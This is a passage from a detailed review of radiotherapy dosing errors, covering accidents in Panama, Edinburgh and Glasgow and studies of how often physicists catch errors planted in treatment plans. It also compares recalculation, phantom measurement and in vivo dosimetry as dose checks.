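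Gilbert tested the idea with a laboratory simulation of this final check. Participants caught more errors when one person called out each item and the other answered than when they checked alone or in pairs without a set procedure. Their attention still lapsed over repeated checks, but Gilbert reports that swapping roles and changing the order of the items helped. That supports the view that routine dulls attention. A redesigned screen also made people more accurate, so both explanations for the missing wedge may be right.

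Involuntary automaticity doesn't depend on trusting computers, and could happen just as easily with a paper list. It doesn't fit Edinburgh, where staff noticed the discrepancy and spent time on it. Toft and Gooderham see similar conditions in Glasgow, but people become automatic at things they do constantly, and Glasgow planned that treatment only about six times a year. They also argue that staff who had warned their managers about such conditions could use the theory as a legal defence. That might be a fair defence, but a resemblance between workplaces isn't enough evidence for the theory.

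Being short of time can explain why people skip a check, but it doesn't explain why five people in Edinburgh spent their time on RadCalc rather than on a three-line calculation. Staff themselves might still blame workload first. Saldaña said the Panama machine treated more than 100 patients a day, well above the IAEA's figure. In Edinburgh, planning began during the weekend on-call period, and the first radiographer did his calculation on Monday morning, the day treatment started, so staff had only hours to resolve the disagreement. The Scottish Government report notes that the centre later strengthened its on-call staffing and added a calculation check for patients who start treatment in that period. But Johnston did not list workload among his principal findings. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during palliative radiotherapy treatment* shows that he did blame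 staffing for another overdose at the same centre two years later, when only one member of the oncology team was available on the busy last Friday before Christmas.

Poor training explains more of that. Johnston's report for the Scottish Government concludes that it probably contributed significantly. The centre did not require radiographers to show that they had completed initial training in RadCalc or to keep up their skills in it. In a covering note, Johnston contrasted Glasgow, where the quality system had failed, with Edinburgh, where individuals had made errors within a well-established one (Scottish Government). His own evidence suggests that the Edinburgh system was also partly at fault. The centre had dropped a different method of calculation, changed instructions without retraining staff, and left an ambiguous instruction in place. Most of his 18 recommendations concern procedures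 and training.

For Panama, the simplest explanation is that no check covered the computer's figure. The physicists could have carried out every check attentively and still missed the error. That would explain what the checkers did without automation bias. But if whoever designed the checks left out the treatment time because they assumed computers don't make mistakes, the bias was in the design, and reminding the checkers to be more sceptical would have done little good. The same could be true of Auckland's checklist. The reason for the omission is on record for Auckland but is a guess for Panama.

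### Explaining a warning away

Staff in both Panama and Edinburgh saw that something was wrong and settled for an answer that let treatment go on, even though the Panama department appeared to trust a computer too much and the Edinburgh department too little. In Panama, treatment continued or resumed after the first chart review, although the patients' symptoms were still unexplained. In Edinburgh, staff accepted "RadCalc doesn't work well for this" as the explanation for the discrepancy.

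That explanation was too easy, because it would have covered a difference of any size. The difference was a factor of two, in a treatment with two beams. Johnston points out that this alone suggested someone had failed to divide the dose between them. A useful explanation would have had to explain why RadCalc was wrong by that amount, and anyone looking for one would soon have gone back to the hand calculation.

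He recommended requiring staff to recheck the source data, how it was entered and the hand calculation whenever the two figures differ by more than the tolerance and the reason isn't immediately clear. That way, nobody has to decide in advance whether to trust the person or the machine. Telling staff to be more suspicious of computers might have helped in Panama, but in Edinburgh it would have strengthened the belief that caused the overdose.

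The rule takes time to follow, and hindsight makes that burden look smaller than it is. Staff explain away small oddities every day, usually correctly, and nobody reports those cases. It would help to know how often RadCalc had raised false alarms in the centre's earlier treatments of this kind. If it had done so in half of them, the staff's doubts were reasonable, and the centre should have fixed its procedure much earlier.

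The rule would not have helped in Glasgow either, where nobody saw a discrepancy until the nineteenth session. Johnston noted that the monitor units in both Scottish accidents were far above the normal figure for the treatment. He suggested comparing each plan with the department's list of expected values, by eye or by software, just before the first session. That check would have flagged the figure of 493 even if nobody in the room had a sense of what was normal.

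## How often do reviewers catch a mistake planted in a plan?

Plan review already includes the comparison Johnston wanted, between a plan's monitor units and the values a department expects. Before the first session, a medical physicist normally checks the finished plan and has to approve it. Researchers have measured how well this works by studying past incident reports and by planting errors in plans to see who notices. In both kinds of study, physicists missed a large share of the errors they could have caught.

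### What the physicist looks at

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the minimum checks that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) expects. The physicist confirms that the plan belongs to the right patient and uses the right CT scan. The isocentre, the point the machine turns around, must match the marks on the patient's skin, and the planned dose must match the prescription. The monitor units, beam sizes and angles should look reasonable, and a second dose calculation should come within 5% of the first. The physicist also checks that the settings have transferred correctly to the record-and-verify system.

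Xia and colleagues write that the accuracy of the prescription is outside a physicist's training and responsibility, although physicists should know the common prescriptions well enough to spot an obvious mistake.

The AAPM's fuller advice is in *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy*, by Ford, Conroy and colleagues (2020), the report of its Task Group 275. The group listed the ways planning can go wrong, called failure modes, and scored each for severity, frequency and the chance of escaping notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk number, so a failure scored 7, 4 and 6 gets 168. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, treat anything above 100 as high-risk. The ten riskiest failures include wrong contours, wrong PTV margins, and a misunderstanding about earlier radiation,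 a pacemaker or a pregnancy.

Task Group 275 provides tables of recommended checks. It also recommends that a physicist look at the plan earlier, while changes are still easy, and that departments stop copying data by hand, automate checks where they can, and adapt the checks to their own incidents.

In a published debate, *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021), Clouser counts 171 possible items to check in the first review alone. Most of the reviewers in a checklist experiment, *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), took less than half an hour per plan. Half an hour allows about ten seconds per item, so physicists have to choose which items to check.

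Reviewers differ in what they check. In *AAPM task group report 275.S*, Schofield, Conroy and colleagues (2023) analysed the task group's 2016 survey of 1,370 people in the United States and Canada. About 23% said that reviewers worked from a mixture of personal and hospital checklists. For 19 of the 28 checks linked to the ten riskiest failures, physicists who said that staff could always discuss errors without repercussions were more likely to do the check than physicists who said "usually" or less. These answers are self-reported, so they can't show how often the checks catch mistakes.

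### What incident reports show

*Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), was an early attempt to compare checks. They started with 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported from 2007 to 2010. None had harmed a patient. They picked out the 292 with the most potential for harm, plus 30 minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each incident. Plan review by a physicist could have caught 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have caught 97%.

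These figures are upper limits on how many errors reviewers catch, because they count the errors visible at each check, and a reviewer can still overlook a visible error. Visible errors are easily confused with detected ones; Nealon and colleagues, for example, cite the 63% as the share of errors that physicists detect.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review*, examined three years of serious near misses at one institution. They found 125 that had gone through a physicist's review and were detectable there. The physicists had caught 47 of them, or 38%.

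The true rate could be higher or lower. The database omits errors that nobody noticed, which makes reviewers look better than they are. But it may also omit errors that a physicist spotted and had a colleague fix without filing a report.

Riegel and colleagues found similarly low rates for some errors in two years of reports from their own department in New York. The physicists' final check caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 with incorrect beam settings. Radiation therapists, who do their own check before the first session, caught many of the errors the physicists had missed. The department also holds a daily meeting to review prescriptions and contours before planning starts, and this caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses.

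Many of the errors physicists miss are minor. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool*, ran an automated check on 159 plans that physicists had already approved, and it flagged errors in about 37% of them. The most common kind concerned imaging, such as a schedule with two types of positioning image when the doctor had prescribed one, which is a real discrepancy but far less serious than a doubled dose.

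### Errors planted on purpose

In a planted-error study, the researchers know exactly how many errors there are to find. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, made six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, which they chose from real incidents for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a treatment, and at least six of them saw each chart. They detected the errors in 67% of 113 chances, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 75%. The average conceals a huge range:

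| Planted error | Detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Isocentre wrong in the X-ray-like image computed from the CT scan | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality assurance | 85% | 58–96% |
| Isocentre wrong in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Nearly everyone correctly checked the planned dose against the prescription, which means comparing two written numbers. A plan made on the wrong CT scan is harder to catch, probably because everything later in the plan, including the contours and the dose map, matches that scan. A reviewer has to go back to the list of scans to see that a different one was meant.

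At an online AAPM workshop in 2021, more than 100 people reviewed two cases with five planted problems in each, including a wrong wedge angle and an undocumented pacemaker. They had 20 minutes per case. *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports detection rates from 21% to 92%, depending on the error. Participants were somewhat better at finding the errors that Task Group 275 considers riskier, but the correlation was weak (0.4).

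People at a workshop on finding errors know to expect them. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) avoided this problem by slipping faulty plans into the weekly meetings where oncologists review each other's cases. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. But more of the senior doctors learned of the study as it went on, and the detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four. Most of the planted plans were for palliative treatment, which doctors may examine less closely, so the early figure could be unusually low. Even so, the rise suggests that people find far more errors when they expect them.

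If so, the 67% from the mock charts probably overstates how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work. That would also help explain why the figure from real near misses was lower, at 38%, though the two sets of errors weren't the same. The mock charts had nearly three errors each, whereas a physicist at work can review many plans before meeting a serious error. The AAPM now promotes planted errors as training for this reason, and its report on simulated errors (AAPM, 2024) describes them as a way to practise detecting rare errors.

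### A checklist for automatically made plans

Nealon and colleagues tested whether a checklist helps reviewers catch errors when software has drawn the contours and built the plan. Their plans came from the Radiation Planning Assistant, the system whose later prototype accepted a margin that was too small. Eight physicists at the MD Anderson hospital in Houston each reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five contained a serious error, such as treatment of the wrong side or a dose scaled too high or too low. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten new plans with similar errors using a 90-item checklist.

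| Reviewers | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 8 physicists (same people, 90 items) | 27 of 40 errors (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| 14 trainees (separate groups, 18 items) | 21 of 40 errors (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the checklist they were worst at spotting wrongly scaled doses, catching 25% of them, but they caught 75% with it. Some of the gain may be due to practice, because by the time they got the checklist they had already worked through ten plans and knew what sort of mistake to expect.

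The physicists found 90 items far too many and said the list repeated checks they already did. Nealon and colleagues cut it to the 18 items that dealt with the software's own output, then tested it with trainee physicists in their final years, who were randomly assigned to work with or without it. Random assignment removed the practice effect. The difference was about as large as before, but with so few people it could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Several trainees in the checklist group also dropped out, leaving six with the checklist and eight without. If the less diligent ones left, the checklist would look more effective than it is.

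The checklist did not make up for missing expertise. In one planted error, the plan did not cover the tumour region as prescribed. Half the physicists found this error without the checklist, and all of them found it with the checklist. Among the trainees, the share rose only from none to one in six. The checklist reminded reviewers to look at the coverage, but they still had to know what adequate coverage looks like.

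The short list still seems worth using, since participants reported that it took no extra time. The experiment has no count of false alarms, however. A longer list gives reviewers more chances to object to a correct plan, and a higher detection rate could partly reflect that they were more willing to object.

### Twenty prostate plans

Court and colleagues did count false alarms, and those counts affect how to interpret the detection rates. They had the prototype make plans for 20 prostate patients, ten typical and ten with difficult anatomy. For five patients, they deliberately entered errors on the request form. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60, and four had a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the protocol's larger one, with one plan containing both errors.

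Five physicists from the same hospital, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans. They worked in a commercial planning system and had the protocol, which gave the correct doses and margins. They did not have the request form or the user guide, because the researchers assumed that reviewers often don't read such documents. Nobody told them to look out for margins, and they followed their own routines.

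The five physicists were good at checking prescriptions. They never questioned a correct one in 90 reviews (18 plans each). Court and colleagues report that 80% of wrong prescriptions were caught, but their own counts give a lower figure. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, which is 80%, but only three caught the one in the second ten, so the total is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Court and colleagues write at one point that the second batch contained two wrong prescriptions, although their list of the plans shows one. With two, the total would be 10 out of 15, or 67%.

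The difference hardly matters with only ten chances to catch a mistake. If those chances are treated as independent, a result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

The physicists did much worse at checking margins. Two did not comment on the margin in any plan, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to most of the correct margins.

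### Why catching everything can mean very little

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong plans they flag, and their specificity is the share of correct plans they pass. Court and colleagues report specificities of 13%, 31% and 63% for the three physicists who checked margins, which corresponds to passing 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 plans with correct margins.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Sensitivity | Correct margins passed | Specificity | Flags that were right |
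|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 16 | 13% | 4 of 18 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 16 | 31% | 4 of 15 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 100% | 10 of 16 | 63% | 4 of 10 |
| D and E (each) | 0 of 4 | 0% | 16 of 16 | 100% | No flags |

A reviewer can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every plan without checking any of them. Physicist A came close to that, flagging 18 of 20 plans. If A had picked the two plans to pass at random, both would have had correct margins in 120 of the 190 possible pairs, so A had a 63% chance of catching every error by luck. The same calculation gives 28% for B and 4% for C, so only C's result is hard to attribute to chance.

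False alarms would be an even bigger problem in a clinic, where wrong margins are presumably much rarer than one plan in five. If 10 plans in every 1,000 had a wrong margin, a reviewer with C's record would flag all 10 and about 371 correct plans. A reviewer like A would flag about 866 correct ones. Colleagues who investigated these flags would almost always find a correct margin, and after a few weeks they would probably treat the reviewer much as the Edinburgh radiographers treated RadCalc.

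The reviewers raised many false alarms because margins are hard to check precisely. Two of the three physicists measured them on the screen with a ruler tool, which is difficult because a margin runs in three dimensions and some of the structures are small. The third rebuilt the margin in the hospital's planning system and compared the two outlines. But different programs expand the same outline slightly differently, and Court and colleagues suggest expecting agreement only to within about 1 mm. The wrong margin differed from the correct one by just 1 mm at the back of the prostate and by 3 mm elsewhere. The 3 mm difference should be visible, but a reviewer who flags every 1 mm difference will flag nearly every margin, including correct ones.

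The researchers tried two ways of making the error easier to see. For the second ten plans, they included either "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of each PTV. These labels were accurate, so a physicist who relied on them would have judged every plan correctly. D and E still missed both wrong margins in that batch, and the other three still flagged many plans labelled as having standard margins. Together, those three passed 6 of 24 correct margins in the first batch and 11 of 24 in the second. The researchers counted this as no improvement, and the rise could easily be due to chance because each batch had different patients. The physicists seem to have paid little attention to the names, possibly because they didn't expect to find margin information there.

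The researchers then added a reference outline 5 mm outside the target to the first ten plans and asked for another review. Specificity did not improve, perhaps partly because 5 mm was not the correct margin for the prostate. A correct PTV would lie 1 mm inside the reference at the back and 1 mm outside it elsewhere, while a wrong one would lie 2 mm inside it all round. Reviewers therefore had to interpret the gap rather than check that two lines matched. One physicist who had ignored margins began flagging them at this stage, but only after the subject had come up.

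The physicists noticed other problems, including poor contours, unmet dose limits and a metal hip that the plan had not accounted for, so carelessness doesn't explain the results well. Experience made no apparent difference to who caught the margin errors. The researchers concluded that departments can't rely on plan review to catch this mistake and should make it harder to enter a wrong margin, for example with default values and a warning when someone changes them.

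That conclusion seems right even though the study was small. Five physicists from one hospital reviewed plans for one type of cancer, and the experiment left out reviews by oncologists and therapists. The percentages could change a lot with other reviewers. But a check that two of five specialists don't do, and the rest can't do accurately, is a weak defence. A meeting like the one in New York could in principle catch wrong margins earlier. Riegel and colleagues believe that theirs does, but their incident reports contain too few margin errors to confirm it.

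### Missed errors and automation bias

None of these experiments compared plans made by a computer with the same plans made by a person, so they can't show that physicists trust automatic plans too much.

There is some reason to doubt that automation bias explains the missed mistakes in the prostate experiment. The software did exactly what the request form specified, and the planted mistakes represented errors in what a person had typed. The two physicists who ignored margins may ignore them in all plans, whether made by a person or by software. Court and colleagues note that three in five checked the margins, which is in line with the Task Group 275 survey about plan review in general. A and B, if anything, distrusted the software's margins far too much. Ignoring margins therefore looks more like a habit than deference to a machine.

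The overall detection rates don't show an effect of automation either. Without a checklist, physicists in Nealon's study caught 68% of the errors in automatic plans, and those in Gopan's study, which was not about automatic planning, caught 67%. The match is probably a coincidence, since the errors, hospitals and reviewers all differed, and those differences could hide a real effect in either direction.

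Researchers could test for automation bias directly by giving two groups of physicists the same faulty plans and telling one group that software had made them and the other that a colleague had. If the first group missed more errors, that would be evidence of the bias. Counting false alarms too would show whether the second group was better at finding errors or just more willing to criticise a colleague.

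## Does recalculating or measuring the dose catch what reviewers miss?

Recalculating and measuring the dose both catch errors that reviewers miss. Each produces a second number that anyone can compare with the first, whereas a reviewer has to sense that the first is wrong. Hospitals have long treated measurement before treatment as the standard check for complex plans, but in the best comparison it did far worse than recalculation. Neither method can reveal that a plan treats the wrong area.

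### What the second program works out for itself

For a simple beam, a checker can use the hand formula that exposed the Panama overdoses, but intensity-modulated plans need software. Some checking programs multiply factors much as a person would, and others model how the beam's energy spreads through the body, according to *TG-219* by Radformation, a company that sells such a program. *TG-219* summarizes the professional guidance in Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues' *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (2021).

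A recalculation copies most of its inputs. Chatchumnan, Vimolnoch and colleagues (2025), in *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy*, checked 50 plans at a Bangkok hospital that treats patients with protons instead of X-rays. The steps are much the same for either:

1. The planning system exports the CT scan, the contours, the machine settings and its own dose map.
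2. The checking program imports all four, so nobody types anything in.
3. The checking program calculates a new dose map from the scan and the settings, using its own description of the beam and its own mathematics.
4. It compares the two maps.

Only the third step is independent. If the scan belongs to the wrong patient or a contour is in the wrong place, both maps contain the same error, so they agree.

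In Edinburgh, a radiographer had to type the prescription into RadCalc. Typing causes mistakes, but it also makes someone go back to the prescription, where they might notice that the plan doesn't match it. Automatic import removes both the typing mistakes and this chance to notice a mismatch.

### How large a difference counts

Two correct programs never agree exactly, so a department needs a limit beyond which someone has to investigate. Chatchumnan and colleagues report that, for the dose at a point, Task Group 219 suggests a limit of 3% in uniform material and 5% where the beam crosses tissues of different density. Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Generation, validation, and benchmarking of a commercial independent Monte Carlo calculation beam model*, add a limit of 7% for places in mixed tissue where the dose is low or changes steeply. At the edge of a beam, moving the point by a millimetre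 can change the dose a lot, so a larger difference there is weaker evidence of an error. According to Radformation, the task group wants physicists to judge the total dose from all the beams, not each beam alone.

Any of these limits would have caught the error in Panama, so the exact figure matters only for much smaller mistakes.

Comparing whole dose maps takes more than a percentage, because a small sideways shift can produce large differences near a steep edge without much clinical effect. Physicists therefore use the gamma index, which combines distance and dose. For each point in one map, the program searches nearby points in the other for the smallest value of

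gamma = √[(distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 3%)²]

The point passes if the result is 1 or less. If the two maps differ by 4% at the same spot, comparing those doses gives a gamma of 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, which fails. But if the dose 1 mm away in the other map differs by only 2%, gamma falls to √(0.25 + 0.44), or 0.83, and the point passes. Under the AAPM's general limit, a physicist investigates if fewer than 90% of points pass.

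A plan can score well despite a serious error in a small area. If the spinal cord makes up 2% of the points, all of those points can fail and the plan can still score 98%. Adamson and colleagues saw a mild version of this in ten plans for patients with several brain tumours. On a strict test of 1% and 1 mm, an average of 99.1% of points passed when they counted nearly the whole dose map, but only 96.7% passed when they counted just the points with at least 80% of the full dose. Including the many low-dose points, which pass easily, had hidden some of the disagreement.

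### Two programs, one mistake

The Australian and New Zealand practice standards, which the Health and Disability Commissioner's expert quoted in the Auckland case, define an independent check as one done by someone who did not do the original work and is not influenced by the person who did it or by that person's workings. Ideally the checker also uses a different method. For software, the equivalent is a separate algorithm, separate beam data, or preferably both.

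In several of the accidents, separate beam data matter more than a separate program. In Maryland, any program that read the file describing the old cobalt source would have repeated the 75% overdose, whereas a calculation from the new source's certificate would have exposed it on the first day. The IAEA reports that 33 patients received the overdose and that 20 of them had died by the time the authorities heard about it. It does not say how many of those deaths the overdose caused, and all 33 were having whole-brain radiation, which doctors often give to people who are already very ill.

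A second program would also have missed the Toulouse error if the hospital had given it the same faulty measurements of the small beams. One way to avoid this is to base the second program on someone else's data. *Implementing log file-based patient-specific QA for VMAT plans* (2026) used a checking program whose beam description came from the manufacturer's reference data for that type of machine. It compared this program with measurements of the local machine and found differences of no more than 2%. If a hospital had measured its small beams at half their true strength, a comparison like this should have shown a large discrepancy, provided it included small beams.

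Physicists may be tempted to adjust the second program until it agrees. The same researchers tuned a correction for the gap between the ends of opposing metal leaves, and *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA* (Barnes, 2025) describes another team that tuned RadCalc to fit its own measurements. This is normal practice and makes false alarms rarer, but each adjustment also brings the second program closer to the data it is there to check. If a physicist adjusts it to fit a wrong measurement, both programs will have the same error.

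An independent recalculation can also miss an error by checking the wrong copy of the plan. In Auckland the planning system's version was correct throughout, so a program reading that version would have approved it. Transfer problems are common, although most are presumably harmless. Barnes cites a study by Donahue and colleagues in which 19.7% of 2,774 plans had at least one data transfer failure, usually at a manual step. Software can catch such failures by comparing each setting in the delivery system with the plan after the last manual step.

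### Running the plan without the patient

Measurement before treatment tests the actual machine. The physicist recalculates the patient's plan for a phantom, a test object that is usually a plastic block with detectors inside. The machine then delivers the plan to the phantom with the same leaf movements and monitor units the patient will get, and the physicist compares the readings with the calculated dose.

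Recalculating or measuring the dose can be a powerful check. It exposed the missing leaf instructions in New York and the missing wedges in Auckland, though in both cases staff did it too late.

A phantom isn't the patient, however, so measuring the dose in one can miss some planning errors. *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system* (2003) noted that a phantom measurement might not reveal a wrongly drawn outline of the patient's body. A wrong margin might also go undetected, because the machine delivers the faulty plan as written and the readings match it.

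That may explain why measurement before treatment could have caught only 1.4% of cases, according to Barnes, in the study of clinic incidents where plan review could have caught 63%. Most of the incidents probably had nothing to do with whether the machine could deliver the plan. Here too, staff may have fixed some problems without reporting them.

A better test is to give hospitals plans that the machine will deliver wrongly. Barnes describes a study in which Lehmann and colleagues copied a plan for precise, high-dose treatment of the spine and added errors of different sizes. Seventeen centres each measured 12 versions without knowing which were faulty. Seven of them passed a total of 17 plans that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%, including six, at four centres, that would have raised it by more than 10%. The other ten centres passed no plan with an increase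 above 5%, so measurement can catch such errors, but the results depended heavily on who used it and where they set their limits. Barnes argues that departments can do without routine measurement, but also cites two studies that found it sensitive to clinically important errors when the limits were suitable.

### Plastic heads in the post

The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), which audits hospitals taking part in cancer trials, has made it possible to compare measurement and recalculation directly. It mails hospitals phantoms shaped like parts of the body, with radiation detectors inside. Each hospital plans and delivers a treatment as if the phantom were a patient, then mails it back, and IROC compares the dose the detectors measured with the planned dose.

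Kry and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement*, compared how well hospitals' own measurements of their plans and IROC's recalculations predicted 339 results for a head-and-neck phantom. With the usual limits, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failures. In a preliminary count of 337 results, the hospitals' measurements flagged one of the 18 phantoms that failed, and recalculation flagged 13.

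With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 49% to 88% for recalculation and from 1% to 26% for measurement, but those ranges don't overlap. Recalculation raised more false alarms at the usual limits, but it did better than the three common types of detector panel and array tested at every limit the researchers tried.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that any recalculation beats any measurement.

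IROC used its own reference beam models rather than the hospital's. A department that buys the same program and fits it to its own data loses some of that independence and may see a much smaller benefit. IROC's method was also well suited to the failures, because a program with better beam data can detect when a planning system models the hospital's machine badly. *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* (2020) cites an analysis in which calculation errors, often caused by such poor modeling, affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones.

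For modest errors, where the phantom passed but with a poor result, neither method did well.

Hospitals have improved since the early audits, at least on the head-and-neck phantom. The older figure in the table comes from the 2020 survey paper, the recent X-ray figures from *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors* (2025), and the proton figures from *Trends and Challenges* (2026), a review of 402 tests at 57 proton centres.

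| Phantom | Beam | Period | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | X-rays | 2001–2011 | 81.6% |
| Head and neck | X-rays | Recent | About 92% |
| Spine | X-rays | Recent | About 83% |
| Brain | Protons | 2009–2024 | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| Prostate | Protons | 2009–2024 | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Lung | Protons | 2009–2024 | 57 of 91 (63%) |
| Liver | Protons | 2009–2024 | 43 of 76 (57%) |

The pass marks are not especially strict. For the proton liver phantom, the dose at each detector only has to be within 7% of the plan. The proton figures include repeat attempts after a failure, so they aren't the share of centres that failed. All 33 liver failures involved the pattern of dose across the phantom, and only seven also involved the dose at a detector, so checking single points would have missed the other 26.

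An audit like this can find an error that affects every patient, such as wrong beam data, before anyone in the department has reason to suspect it. It cannot catch a mistake in a single patient's plan or, as the two audits in Panama showed, anything staff do differently when treating real patients.

### Measuring during treatment

In vivo dosimetry is the only one of these checks done while the patient is being treated. The older method uses a small detector on the skin. According to *Two-dimensional in vivo dose verification using portal imaging and correlation ratios* (2014), placing and reading the detector takes time and invites mistakes, and the result covers only one point at or near the surface. In Auckland, that point was in the beam where an error would have mattered least. The Health and Disability Commissioner reports that the clinic afterwards began putting a diode detector in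 every beam for treatments of that type and planned to add an imaging panel.

Many treatment machines already have such a panel for imaging the patient's position. It sits on the far side of the patient and records the radiation that comes through. Software uses this recording to calculate the dose inside the body. Because the panel records the whole beam, it can reveal a missing wedge or leaves that haven't moved.

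Measuring the dose during treatment can also reveal problems that arise after every earlier check. Examples in *Investigation of a real-time EPID-based patient dose monitoring safety system* (2016) include changes in the patient's anatomy, an accidental change to the plan, and treatment of the wrong patient. By then, the Netherlands Cancer Institute had fully replaced pre-treatment measurement with panel dosimetry. The Edinburgh Cancer Centre, where staff overrode RadCalc in 2015, has also used panels on a large scale. Nailon, Welsh and colleagues' *EPID-based in vivo dosimetry using Dosimetry Check™* (2018) reports five years of its results from 3,795 patients.

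The drawback is that the patient has already received the dose by the time there is a reading. If staff look at the result after the first of 20 sessions, they can still prevent 95% of an overdose. In New York, the patient would already have received 13 Gy by the time of a reading after the first session, but that reading would have spared the patient the other 26 Gy. When the whole treatment is given in a single session, a result afterwards comes too late to prevent any of the overdose. The 2016 study therefore investigated a system that monitors the panel's readings while the beam is on, so that staff could stop the beam partway through.

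The table compares the three methods on the kinds of error seen in earlier accidents and a few others that phantom tests and panels revealed.

| Error | Recalculation | Measurement before treatment | Measurement during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software miscalculates (Panama) | Yes | Yes, with the patient's actual plan | Yes, once treatment has begun |
| Someone misapplies a correct result (Glasgow) | Only if it starts from the final machine setting | Yes, with the final setting | Yes, once treatment has begun |
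| Wrong beam data (Toulouse) | Only with beam data from elsewhere | Only with a suitable detector | Only with a suitable detector |
| Settings change after export (Auckland) | Only if it reads the delivery system | Only if staff run it after the change | Only in the beams that staff measure |
| Leaves are out of position | No | If the effect is large enough | If the effect is large enough |
| Patient has lost weight or is lying wrongly | No | No | Often |
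| Wrong prescription, contour or margin | No | No | No |

A dose check catches a leaf error only if the error changes the dose by more than the check's limit. The 2025 phantom study cites work in which shifting a whole bank of leaves by 1 mm changed the dose to the target by 3.7%, and shifting it by 2 mm changed it by 7.2%. A check with a 5% limit would catch the 2 mm shift but not the 1 mm shift.

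The last row should worry departments most, because only a person or software that compares the plan with the protocol can catch a margin that is too small.

### Staff time and false alarms

Measuring every plan takes time on a treatment machine that could otherwise be treating patients, and someone has to set up the phantom. Barnes reports that in a British survey repeated in 2014, a quarter of departments wanted to stop measuring individual plans altogether, and 36% had never changed a plan because of a measurement. In a much more recent survey, that figure was 23%. Nearly all their plans may have been good, or staff may sometimes have repeated a failed measurement, or explained it away, until they could go ahead. We can't tell which from the surveys.

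British departments have since moved towards measuring selectively. In the recent survey, departments measured anywhere from 1% to 100% of their plans, but most measured a fairly small share. About half still measured when they introduced a new technique or changed the planning process, 21% measured complex plans, and 30% measured a random sample. This seems a sensible use of limited time, since departments such as Épinal made their errors when they introduced a new technique.

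Recalculating the dose takes much less work per plan than measuring it, and for some newer treatments it is the only practical check before the beam goes on. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff make a new plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, so they can't measure its dose in a phantom first. *Beam model development and clinical experience with RadCalc* (2025) covers 4,085 plans from one such service, including plans made in advance.

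A bigger worry is how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Barnes describes a comparison by Milder and colleagues in which six plans failed measurement and five failed recalculation, but none of the 11 failures involved a wrong dose. Set-up mistakes with the measuring equipment explained the six measurement failures, and differences between the two algorithms explained the five recalculation failures.

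Recalculation tends to raise alarms in predictable places. Li and Price (2023), in *Commissioning of Mobius3D/FX for patient-specific quality assurance*, compared it with measurement for 168 plans, and the two methods disagreed on 23 of them. These involved lungs, metal implants, small targets or high-energy breast treatments. It isn't always clear which method is right in such cases. A phantom of uniform plastic contains no lung, so a measurement can pass while the planning system gets the real patient wrong. In the study by Adamson and colleagues, one small target differed by more than 7% on recalculation yet passed measurement perfectly. (A founder of the company that makes the checking program was involved in that study, and a distributor helped to pay for it.)

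Panels also produce many alarms. *Evaluation of interfraction setup variations for postmastectomy radiation therapy* (2019) reports 1,190 panel measurements, about 15% of which were lost to technical problems, such as a panel in the wrong position. Of the rest, 64 (6.3%) were out of tolerance, although every plan had passed its measurement before treatment. The causes included the patient's position and objects accidentally left in the beam, so many of these alarms were real, if minor.

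A department can reduce the burden by setting two limits, for example by halting treatment when the measured dose differs from the planned one by 20% and investigating smaller differences between sessions. At the Institut Curie in Paris, panel doses over two years differed from the planned ones by 1.9% on average, with a spread of 5.2% (Celi, Costa and colleagues, 2016, *EPID based in vivo dosimetry system*). If the spread is a standard deviation and the differences follow a bell curve, a 5% limit would flag about 37% of measurements, a 10% limit about 7%, and a 20% limit roughly one in 4,000. Real measurements have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so a 20% limit would be triggered more often than that. It would still be triggered so rarely that staff might take it seriously, and it would have caught the overdoses in Panama, New York and Edinburgh.

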